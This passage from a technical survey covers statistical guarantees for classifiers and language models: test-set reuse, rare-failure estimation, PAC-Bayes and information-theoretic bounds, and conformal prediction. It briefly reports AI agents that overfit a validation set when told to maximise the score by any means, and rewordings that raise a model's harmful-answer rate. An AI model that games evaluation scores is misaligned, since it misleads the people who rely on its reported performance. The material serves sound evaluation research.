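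According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if developers choose k models in advance and test them on the same n examples, the estimated error rates have errors on the order of √(log k / n). If developers use earlier results to choose each model, the errors can be as large as √(k/n).

Testing each model on a fresh sample avoids overfitting to a reused one but requires far more cases. The formulas in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) imply that estimating twenty error rates to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 33,000 cases if the models are fixed in advance, and about 670,000 if each model gets its own sample. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm that lets analysts check many successive hypotheses on one sample while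 provably avoiding overfitting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests a simpler approach for benchmark contests, keeping several test sets and using each one only for model selection after its round.

### How much reuse hurts in practice

In ordinary research, models seem to overfit test sets much less than the theory allows. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet when researchers rebuilt the test sets, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images, not to reuse of the test sets. One reason for the mild overfitting, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck.

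Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful models are easy to describe. They had AI agents develop models using scores on a validation set, then gave a fresh agent only the training data and a summary of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fresh agent largely matched the original performance. Such a short summary cannot carry much information about individual validation examples.

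The protection disappeared when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

Leaderboards with several criteria are also easier to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for dividing questions between two models, then combining the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the combined rule came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. The figure was 95% when the leaderboard showed the scores on each task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often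 this problem occurs in ordinary development.

Overfitting is mild in ordinary research, but that is a weak basis for a certificate. A company selling a product has a reason to optimize for the test score, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether it did.

### The margin on certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is also a proportion measured on a finite sample, which is often small because certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues reported that randomized smoothing took 110 seconds per image, and at that rate 10,000 images would take almost 13 days.

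Suppose the company tries to certify 1,000 fresh X-rays, and 900 are both correctly labelled and certified. The other 100 are wrong or uncertified, which gives a binomial upper bound of 11.7% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The certified accuracy on D is therefore at least 88.3% at that confidence, compared with 90% on the sample.

With randomized smoothing, the 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each X-ray lowers that figure to 88.2%. If the company tried several noise levels on the same 1,000 images and reported only the best result, it must also correct for that selection.

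### Making failures more common

Methods for certifying rarer failures add assumptions that rule out some of the hidden regions in the two-classifier argument. Importance sampling draws cases from a second distribution Q, under which failures are common, and gives each failure x a weight of D(x)/Q(x). Suppose 100 of 1,000 draws from Q are failures, and each is 100 million times more likely under Q than under D. The estimated failure rate under D is then 0.1 divided by 100 million, or one in a billion.

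Estimating the failure rate under D by reweighting a sample from Q requires the probability of each sampled case under both distributions, and Q must be able to produce every kind of failure. If Q almost never produces some kind, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low, with nothing in the data to reveal the problem. The method can't be used for X-rays, because nobody can calculate the probability of a particular X-ray under D.

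Importance sampling is well suited to language models because they choose their answers at random with calculable probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given request. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results to correct for the change. On five small models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

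The comparison excluded requests whose 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so it did not test the smallest estimates, some below one in a billion. The method also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and its results apply only to the exact wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

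In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied random inputs instead of random answers. They fed tiny models strings of independently drawn tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model and calculated the reference values from 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

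However, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring the methods, using a formula fitted to the reference values, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) left out that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero.

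### Multiplying small probabilities

Redundancy is another way to reach very low failure rates. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or three in a trillion. Testers can check each version with three million failure-free tests, then use the independence assumption to calculate the system's failure rate.

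The result depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can establish that they do. At one input per second, independent versions would give the wrong majority answer about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the probability of a wrong majority answer anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to watch for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show none.

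The available evidence is against independent failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Image classifiers probably have the same problem, since the shared mistakes that make test sets safer to reuse also make a second classifier less useful as a check on the first.

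Wu and Hilton's alternative to importance sampling makes a similar assumption inside a single model. It records the model's internal activity on n inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part to create n² artificial records, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. The method chooses the parts to be uncorrelated but then treats them as independent, which is a stronger condition. Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimates the probabilities of rare outputs, especially the rarest. Overestimates are safer than underestimates for a warning, but a developer with a zero from importance sampling and an overestimate from this method would have little idea of the true rate.

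The method exists because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Extending a trend

Some methods measure moderately rare events and extrapolate to rarer ones. Butler and Finelli tried this with records of a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target for a ten-hour mission once programmers had removed 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

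In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating the probability that the model produces an unwanted answer, even if it has not done so yet. They convert these probabilities into scores, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to predict how risky the riskiest query would be in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, predicts this straight line for many distributions but not all.

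In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

These forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment, and that the tail of the score distribution keeps its shape beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. A separate fault that affects one query in ten million would probably not affect the ten highest scores.

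Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare event by reaching it through a series of less rare ones and multiplying their conditional probabilities. Its estimates were less biased than those of the rival methods but more scattered, and Parulekar and Liu describe it as a tool for estimating risk, not for certifying safety. Their tests also show that any such method is hard to check, because even 4.3 billion random inputs produce a one-in-a-billion output only about four times, which gives the reference value a standard error of roughly 48%.

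## Guarantees computed from the training data

Labelled cases are expensive, and a hospital with 300 examples of a rare disease would rather train on all of them than set some aside for a test. But the training sample can't be treated as a test sample, because the algorithm chose the classifier to fit it. The generalization gap is the classifier's error rate on the data distribution D minus its error rate on the training sample. A classifier that memorises its sample makes no errors on it, so its gap equals its error rate on D.

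An upper limit on the gap between a classifier's training error and its true error would let us certify its error rate from its training score, without test cases. Researchers also hope that such a limit would explain why networks with more parameters than training examples predict well, which a test score can't explain.

### No free lunch

An algorithm with few training errors and a guaranteed small gap has learned its task, but no algorithm can do this for every D. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved several versions of this result, which is now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. In the original version, every learning algorithm has the same error rate on inputs outside its training sample, averaged with equal weight over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. With two classes, the rate is 50%.

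Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a small example about bowls of oatmeal that also applies to X-rays. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe an X-ray completely, so only eight different X-rays exist, and each has one correct label. The training sample contains six of them. The other two can be labeled in four ways, all of which fit the sample equally well. The table shows how many errors two classifiers make on the unseen pair.

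| True labels of the unseen pair | Classifier answers "no, no" | Classifier answers "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes, no | 1 | 0 |
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of answers gives the same numbers in a different order, so the average is always one error in two. The general proof is no harder, because whatever an algorithm answers for an unseen input, exactly half of the labellings that agree with the sample make that answer wrong.

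The theorem limits what anyone can promise about learning in advance. It doesn't conflict with distribution-free certificates from a test sample, which measure the classifier's error after training. If the labels really were arbitrary, the classifier would get about half of its new test cases wrong, and the bound on its error rate would come out above 50%.

### The argument about induction

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose among algorithms, keeps the one that does best on data set aside from training. On Wolpert's reading, keeping the one that does worst, called anti-cross-validation, is equally justified. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes a similar point about two scientists who choose differently from the same set of favourite algorithms. Each scientist's way of choosing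 is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem gives no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

The conclusion depends on the equal weights, under which the labels of seen inputs carry no information about the labels of unseen ones. Critics objected that Wolpert had simply assumed a universe in which nobody can learn. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise holds that learning is possible only if we exclude such artificial cases. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, and that as many choices of weights favour one algorithm as favour its rival.

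Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the critics accepted this burden too readily. Wolpert must also justify the equal weights and the assumption that any probability distribution governs which learning problems arise. A weaker statement holds without the weights: for every algorithm that receives only data, there is a task on which it fails and some other algorithm succeeds. In a textbook version, if the sample covers at most half of the inputs, some labelling gives the algorithm an expected error rate of at least 25%, because it can do no better than guess on the unseen half.

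Their own answer is that the user gives many standard algorithms a model class as well as data. The model class is the set of classifiers to choose from, and a guarantee can be relative to it. For example, if an algorithm picks the classifier with the fewest errors on n training examples from a list of k, then for every D its expected error rate exceeds that of the best classifier on the list by at most √(ln k / 2n). With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. The same mathematics shows that an algorithm that picks the classifier with the most training errors has an expected error rate within 2.6 points of the worst on the list. Anyone who believes that the list contains a good classifier therefore has a reason to minimise training errors.

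This refutes the claim that all algorithms are equally justified, but it does not justify the choice of list, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. Justifying that choice requires an earlier inference with its own assumptions, and the regress leads back to David Hume's question of why past observations should be a guide to future ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that their answer fits deep learning less well, because the algorithm is hard to separate from the model class there.

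### How much the weights record about the sample

Another kind of guarantee depends on how heavily the algorithm used its sample. An algorithm that ignores the sample and always returns the same weights has no gap on average, since its training sample is as good as a test sample. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extend this to algorithms that use the sample a little. They measure the use by the mutual information I between the sample and the learned weights, which is how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the sample, on average. The unit below is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer,

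> size of the expected gap ≤ √(I / 2n).

To derive this, compare the real situation with one in which the weights come from a different, independent sample:

- With independent weights, the gap is an average of n independent terms, each with mean zero and a range of 1. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, then limits the average of exp(λ × gap) to exp(λ²/8n) for every positive λ.
- Moving to the real weights changes the joint distribution of sample and weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is exactly I for this change. A general inequality then limits the real average of λ × gap to I + λ²/8n.
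- Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(8nI), gives √(I / 2n). The same steps with the sign reversed limit a negative gap.

For a gap of at most 1% from 50,000 examples, I can be at most 2 × 50,000 × 0.01², or 10 nats. That is enough to identify one of about 22,000 equally likely possibilities. One 16-bit weight can store about 11 nats, and a modern network has millions of weights. The weights' random initial values don't count toward I, because they carry no information about the sample, but everything training adds counts.

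A large I does not imply a large gap. If a program copies the whole training sample into weights that the network never uses, I becomes very large, but the classifier's answers and its gap stay the same.

The inequality also concerns an average over all the samples D might have produced. Xu and Raginsky's version for a single training run requires far more data. By their formula, an algorithm that records 10 nats needs about 4.1 million examples to keep the gap below 1% with 95% probability.

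*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that for a deterministic algorithm with continuous data and weights, I is infinite and the bound is vacuous. This happens even when the algorithm just averages n numbers. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) instead uses the information that the output holds about each example. If the numbers are normally distributed, their average holds only about 1/(2n) nats about any one of them. This information depends on the unknown D, so putting an estimate into the formula does not give a certificate, although Bu and colleagues say their bound is easy to estimate in practice.

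### Risk certificates

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace I with a quantity that a company can calculate. The company first fixes a prior Q₀ over the network's weights without using the examples later used to certify the result. Training then produces a second distribution Q over the weights. The certificate covers a randomised classifier that draws fresh weights from Q for every image.

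Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, give this version, where ê is the randomised classifier's average share of errors on n certifying examples and KL is the divergence of Q from Q₀:

> error rate ≤ (√(ê + c) + √c)², where c = (KL + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every Q at once, so the training algorithm may choose Q by any method. The prior is only a reference point here, not a belief. The table shows the bound for 10,000 examples, an average error rate of 0.5% and 95% confidence.

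| Guarantee | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Plain test-set bound, 50 errors | 0.63% |
| PAC-Bayes, KL = 0 | 0.88% |
| PAC-Bayes, KL = 100 nats | 3.1% |
| PAC-Bayes, KL = 1,000 nats | 21% |
| PAC-Bayes, KL = 5,000 nats | vacuous |

The divergence grows quickly as more weights move away from the prior. In experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the prior gave each weight a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005. If Q uses the same standard deviation, shifting one weight's mean by 0.005 adds half a nat to the divergence, so doing so for 2,000 weights adds 1,000 nats.

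They therefore train the prior too, on 50% to 80% of the data. They train Q on all of the data and compute the guarantee from the examples that the prior did not use. The last stage of training, from the prior to Q, must not move the weights far. If it doesn't move them at all, those examples are an ordinary test sample, and the plain test-sample bound is tighter.

The method is most attractive when data are scarce. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues took four datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples and deleted up to 98% of each. At 98%, the smallest dataset has about 75 examples left, and holding out a tenth gives a test set of at most eight. At the comparison's 96.5% confidence level, a perfect score on eight examples guarantees only that the error rate is at most 34%. When data were this scarce, holding some out also made the ordinary networks worse, because they had less to learn from. The PAC-Bayes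 certificates were competitive with the test-set bounds.

An earlier paper, *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020), reports much tighter values on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than previous work did. These certificates also cover only the randomised classifier, so a company that ships one fixed set of weights, such as the centre of Q, has no certificate for it. In the 2021 experiments, however, the randomised and fixed classifiers had similar test errors.

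### Why no formula is tight for every network

Researchers have proposed many other formulas that predict the gap from properties of a trained network, such as the size of its weights. None of them is tight across the board. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether someone might still find one that is. They proved that nobody can, given these premises:

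- The estimate of the error rate uses only the training sample, the learned classifier and the model class.
- The model class is rich enough to produce every possible labelling of some set of d inputs.
- The training sample has at most d/2 examples.
- The estimate must be accurate for every training algorithm and for every D that some classifier in the class fits perfectly.

Under these premises, no estimate is reliably within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error rate when d is large.

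The proof resembles the no-free-lunch argument. Suppose there are 20,000 different X-rays, all equally common, with labels decided by coin flips, and a company trains on 10,000 draws. One algorithm, by luck, returns the true labelling. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the sample. In both cases, the estimate is computed from the sample and a labelling that agrees with it and is otherwise random, and these inputs occur with the same probabilities. The first algorithm has an error rate of zero, while the second gets about half of the unseen X-rays wrong, for an error rate of about 25% or more. The inputs can't distinguish the two cases, and no single estimate is within 12.5 points of both error rates.

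A test sample avoids the problem because it supplies labels that the training sample does not contain. Assumptions about D can avoid it too, since real diagnoses are not random. Knowing the training algorithm also helps in some cases. For example, an algorithm that always returns the same classifier is easy to assess from its training errors. But Gastpar and colleagues found that if an algorithm does well on part of a sufficiently rich class of tasks, no estimate of its error rate is accurate across the whole class.

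The example has 11 labels. Each input is a string of numbers from 0 to 10, and its true label is the remainder when a weighted sum of those numbers is divided by 11. Any two such rules disagree on 10 of every 11 inputs, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong 91% of the time. When there are fewer examples than numbers in the string, more than one rule fits the sample. An algorithm that favours a particular set of rules can succeed if the true rule belongs to that set, but the sample is often not enough to tell whether it does. For some true rules, any estimate of the error rate is off by at least 45 points at least 40% of the time, which is at best slightly better than choosing between 0% and 91% by coin flip.

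These theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network, and Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about how far the theorems apply. Someone who only wants a certificate for one network may not care whether the formula is tight for all the others. But a tight value must rely on some assumption or preference. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior expresses that assumption or preference, and the bound is tight only if training ends near the prior with few errors.

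### Networks that fit noise

Large networks often fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) studies a simpler case, linear regression, which predicts a number and measures error by the squared difference. When there are more parameters than examples, many linear rules fit every training point exactly, including the noise, and the least-norm method picks the one with the smallest weights.

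In their examples, the inputs are normally distributed, and the learned rule's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the sample size. Their result covers any bound on this excess error that depends only on the learned rule, the sample size and the confidence level, provided the bound is valid for a broad family of distributions and does not grow sharply when data are added. For most sample sizes, such a bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time, even as the true excess error goes to zero.

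The reason is that a second distribution yields the same learned rules. Its inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the sample. Many entries appear exactly once in training, the rule reproduces their noise, and the same entries appear again when the rule is used, so the excess error stays large. A valid bound must allow for this bad case, and because the bound depends only on the rule and the sample size, it is equally large in the good case. The repeated inputs would be visible in the training sample. The theorem of Bartlett and Long therefore does not cover bounds that use the sample itself, but the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues does.

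### Verifying a training run

One way to use knowledge of the algorithm is to measure how much the result depends on any one training example. If replacing one example never changes the loss at any input by more than ε, the expected gap is at most ε. An example removed from the training sample is a fresh example for the retrained classifier, and replacing it raises its loss by at most ε.

Mathematicians usually derive ε from assumptions that deep networks often violate, concerning the loss function and the size of the training steps. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker showed how to compute a limit by applying interval propagation to training. At every step, their program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The interval between them contains the value the weight would have if up to k training examples were different. After the last step, the program carries these intervals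 through the network to find how far the loss on a given example could vary.

This proof covers training sets close to the real one, but the expected gap depends on every training set that D might produce. The method therefore computes limits for larger values of k, multiplies each by exp(−βk), and takes the largest result. It then multiplies that result by a factor that allows for an unusually stable sample. With β = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the factor is about 3.9.

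For a fixed starting point and order of examples, the weight intervals provably contain the weights produced by any training set within k replacements. The final bound is on the expected gap, an average over training samples, so it does not bound the gap of the classifier the company has just trained.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a bound on the actual gap, but it is much looser. It uses intervals wide enough for every possible training set. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is informative only if replacing the entire training set cannot change the loss at any input by more than about 1.7% of the loss's range.

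The main bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones with valid proofs, and competitive with numerical estimates. On a toy dataset, one of those estimates was consistently below the true gap, so it was not a valid bound. The tests covered handwritten digits, photographs and hate speech, but the trained networks were tiny. Most had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons and were trained on 500 examples, and those for photographs and text used features from a larger, fixed network. The intervals widen as the network gets deeper or is trained for longer, which can make the bound vacuous.

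The practical version also averages the loss variation over another 500 to 1,000 labelled examples, so it does not save test data. Testing the actual classifier on 1,000 examples would give an upper limit on its error rate at most four percentage points above its test error.

### Bounds for large models

For language models, the loss is often the number of bits needed to encode the next token. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2 Small's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.6 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtains a bound of 14.84 bits from a calibration sample of 200,000, which is non-vacuous because it is below the loss from guessing. However, 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens, while the measured loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 165. With a calibration sample of 32,000, the bound is 20.11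 bits, which is worse than guessing over the whole vocabulary. The result is better for the larger Gemma-2B, with a bound of 13.60 bits, compared with 18.0 for a uniform guess and a measured loss of 6.43.

A developer can get tighter bounds by learning less from the data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and bounds the performance of an optimised prompt. But under a uniform prior, picking 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 541 nats, and with 100 examples the bound on the generalisation gap is √(541/200), or 164%, which is vacuous. The paper therefore uses more informative priors.

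The strongest result for a large model so far comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Their PAC-Bayes bound gets looser as the learned update to the model takes more bits to encode, so they made the update as short as possible. They first trained a teacher with an ordinary update, then trained a student to imitate it using far fewer trainable parameters, and finally rounded those parameters to five levels.

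Their formula lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about seven percentage points for an update of 5,000 bits and 456,285 training questions, the number in their mathematics dataset. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. At 95% confidence, the bounds were within 6–11% of the students' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and 9–51% above the original model's accuracy. A standard form of compact update on the same model gave vacuous bounds.

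Zhu and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only new questions from the training distribution, and that nobody has shown much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy. The proof also assumes that the original model was fixed before the training questions were drawn. Some of those questions come from public benchmarks, so this assumption fails if the model had already learned from them.

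This guarantee is still much weaker than one computed from a test sample. With 4,096 fresh questions from the same distribution, a standard test-set bound would be only 1.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy, and it would apply to the uncompressed teacher as well as the student.

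## Guarantees for subgroups, single cases and training procedures

A bound on an error rate applies to the average over all patients, whether it comes from a test sample or from the training data. A classifier that is right for 95% of patients may be right for everyone in a group that makes up 90% of patients and for only half of the rest, since 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. The X-ray classifier made 50 errors on 10,000 test images. If 200 of those images came from children and all 50 errors were among them, it would have been wrong on a quarter of the children's images, but its bound of 0.63% would be the same.

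If the company identifies children as a subgroup in advance, it can treat their 200 images as a separate test sample. Because the sample is small, even zero errors would only support a bound of 1.5%. Guarantees are harder to give for groups that nobody listed, or for a single patient who wants to know about one X-ray.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For an X-ray, the set may contain "pneumonia", "no pneumonia", both or neither. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

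Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction. It needs some labelled cases, called calibration cases, that played no part in training. Suppose the company has nine and wants its sets to be right 80% of the time:

1. For each calibration case, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
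2. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. Take the score in position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, rounding up if necessary. The threshold is therefore 0.60.
4. For a new X-ray, include every label whose score is at most 0.60, which means every label with a probability of at least 40%.

If the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 70%, the set contains only "pneumonia". If it gives 55%, the set contains both labels.

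The correct label of the new X-ray also has a score, which is still unknown. If the ten patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, this score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth (ignoring ties). The set misses the correct label only if the score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time.

This argument holds even for a bad classifier, whose high scores raise the threshold and put both labels in most sets. A target of 95% requires at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so every set has to contain every label. The company must also choose its scoring method before it uses the calibration cases. If it tries two methods on those cases and keeps the better one, the guarantee no longer holds.

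### What the guarantee averages over

Coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct label. The 80% in the example is an average over both the new patient and the nine calibration cases. Once the company has drawn its nine cases, the threshold is fixed, and the share of later patients whose sets contain the correct label may be above or below 80%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of that share for independent draws without ties. In the example, the share follows a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2, so it averages 80% but falls below 60% for about 7% of samples. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the share is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of the target.

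A slightly higher threshold makes this guarantee similar to an error-rate certificate. If the company uses the 961st of its 999 scores instead of the 950th, it can say with 95% confidence that its sets will be right for at least 95% of later patients. This version requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones.

It also fails for full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both training and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a scoring rule with which average coverage is still 95%, but for nearly 5% of large samples the prediction sets miss almost every later patient.

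Average coverage over new patients can also hide higher error rates for some of them. Prediction sets that contain both labels are never wrong, so all the errors fall on the other patients. If 20% of patients get both labels and overall coverage is 95%, the sets for the remaining patients are wrong 6.25% of the time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a doctor's predictions could have 95% coverage overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

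### Coverage for each single input

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly the same X-ray. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can offer one without assumptions about the data distribution D. Barber and colleagues restate the result and extend it to groups. Its premises are:

- The method learns from n independent draws from D.
- For every possible D, coverage is at least 95% at practically every single input.
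- On the distribution where the method is used, no exact input ever has a positive probability, so inputs do not repeat.

Under these premises, the set for any X-ray contains any given label, even a clearly wrong one, with a probability of at least 95% over the samples. With two labels, the set therefore contains both at least 90% of the time.

To see why, take an X-ray x that plainly shows healthy lungs. Change D slightly so that, once in a billion draws, it produces x with the label "pneumonia". Since x practically never occurs otherwise, nearly everyone with exactly this X-ray now has pneumonia. The guarantee covers the changed distribution too, so the set for x must contain "pneumonia" at least 95% of the time. But a sample of 10,000 draws has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the added case, and otherwise it looks just like a sample from the original D. So under the original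 D, the set for x must also contain "pneumonia" at least 95% of the time, apart from a tiny difference that shrinks to zero as the added case is made rarer.

The method must therefore give uninformative answers on easy distributions as well as hard ones. Digital X-rays can repeat in principle, but this weakens the argument only slightly as long as each exact image has probability much less than 1/n.

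The problem disappears if inputs repeat often. In the earlier table, each X-ray had one of only three appearances, so the company could compute a separate threshold for each appearance. Coverage at each input can also approach 95% as the sample grows if we assume that similar X-rays carry similar risks. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that assumes instead that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

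### Coverage for groups

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, whatever defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. At most 0.5% of all patients then get a wrong set, and even if they all belong to one group that is a tenth of the population, they make up only 5% of that group.

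Their main theorem is about predicting a range for a number, such as a fall in blood pressure. It shows that, when inputs do not repeat, no method gives essentially shorter ranges on average than this one. If prediction errors follow the same bell curve for everyone, a 99.5% range is 43% longer than a 95% range, and computing it takes at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19.

The demand is so hard to meet because "every group" includes groups that no one would think of, such as an arbitrary collection of patients for whom the method happens to do badly. Naming the groups in advance makes the problem much easier. If they do not overlap, the company computes a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. Each group needs at least 19 cases, so if a group makes up 1% of the patients, the company needs about 1,900 cases in total. Coverage in each group also holds if the groups'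 proportions change, provided the mix of patients within each group stays the same.

The groups can also be defined by the correct label, which gives 95% coverage both among patients who have pneumonia and among those who do not. The company doesn't know a new patient's label, so it compares each possible label's score with the threshold from that label's calibration cases. A label with fewer than 19 calibration cases is included in every prediction set.

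Groups often overlap, however. A woman of 70 whose X-ray comes from an old machine belongs to at least three. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, build each patient's threshold by adding up one contribution for each group the patient belongs to. They fit the contributions by quantile regression, treating the new patient as one more data point with a trial score. Coverage is then at least 95% in every named group. If the scores vary continuously, it is also at most

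> 95% + G / ((n + 1) × p),

where G is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration cases and p is the group's share of patients. With 20 groups and 10,000 cases, the upper limit for a group with 2% of the patients is 105%, so the sets for that group could contain every label. With 100,000 cases, its coverage lies between 95% and 96%.

The same method works for weighted groups. For example, a weight might be highest at age 60 and fade for older and younger patients, so the guarantee applies to people of roughly that age without a sharp cut-off. The user chooses d basic weights, and the guarantee covers every combination of them that is never negative. But once d reaches n + 1, the regression can match any trial score, and every set contains every label.

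For richer families, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that limits how sharply the threshold can vary. Coverage may then fall below 95% for some weights, but the method estimates by how much. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that their approach requires choosing the family of weights in advance and may produce sets too large to be useful.

A natural family is "patients similar to this one", meaning everyone within some distance of a given input. Barber and colleagues measure such a family's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. For groups defined by distance across d features, the VC dimension is d + 1. If it is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of cases, a guarantee that holds for all exchangeable samples, as conformal guarantees do, again requires prediction sets as large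 as the crude method's. A greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so 25,000 cases are too few for groups defined by pixel distance. Ten clinical measurements give a dimension of only 11, low enough for a large sample to improve on the crude method.

### Stated probabilities

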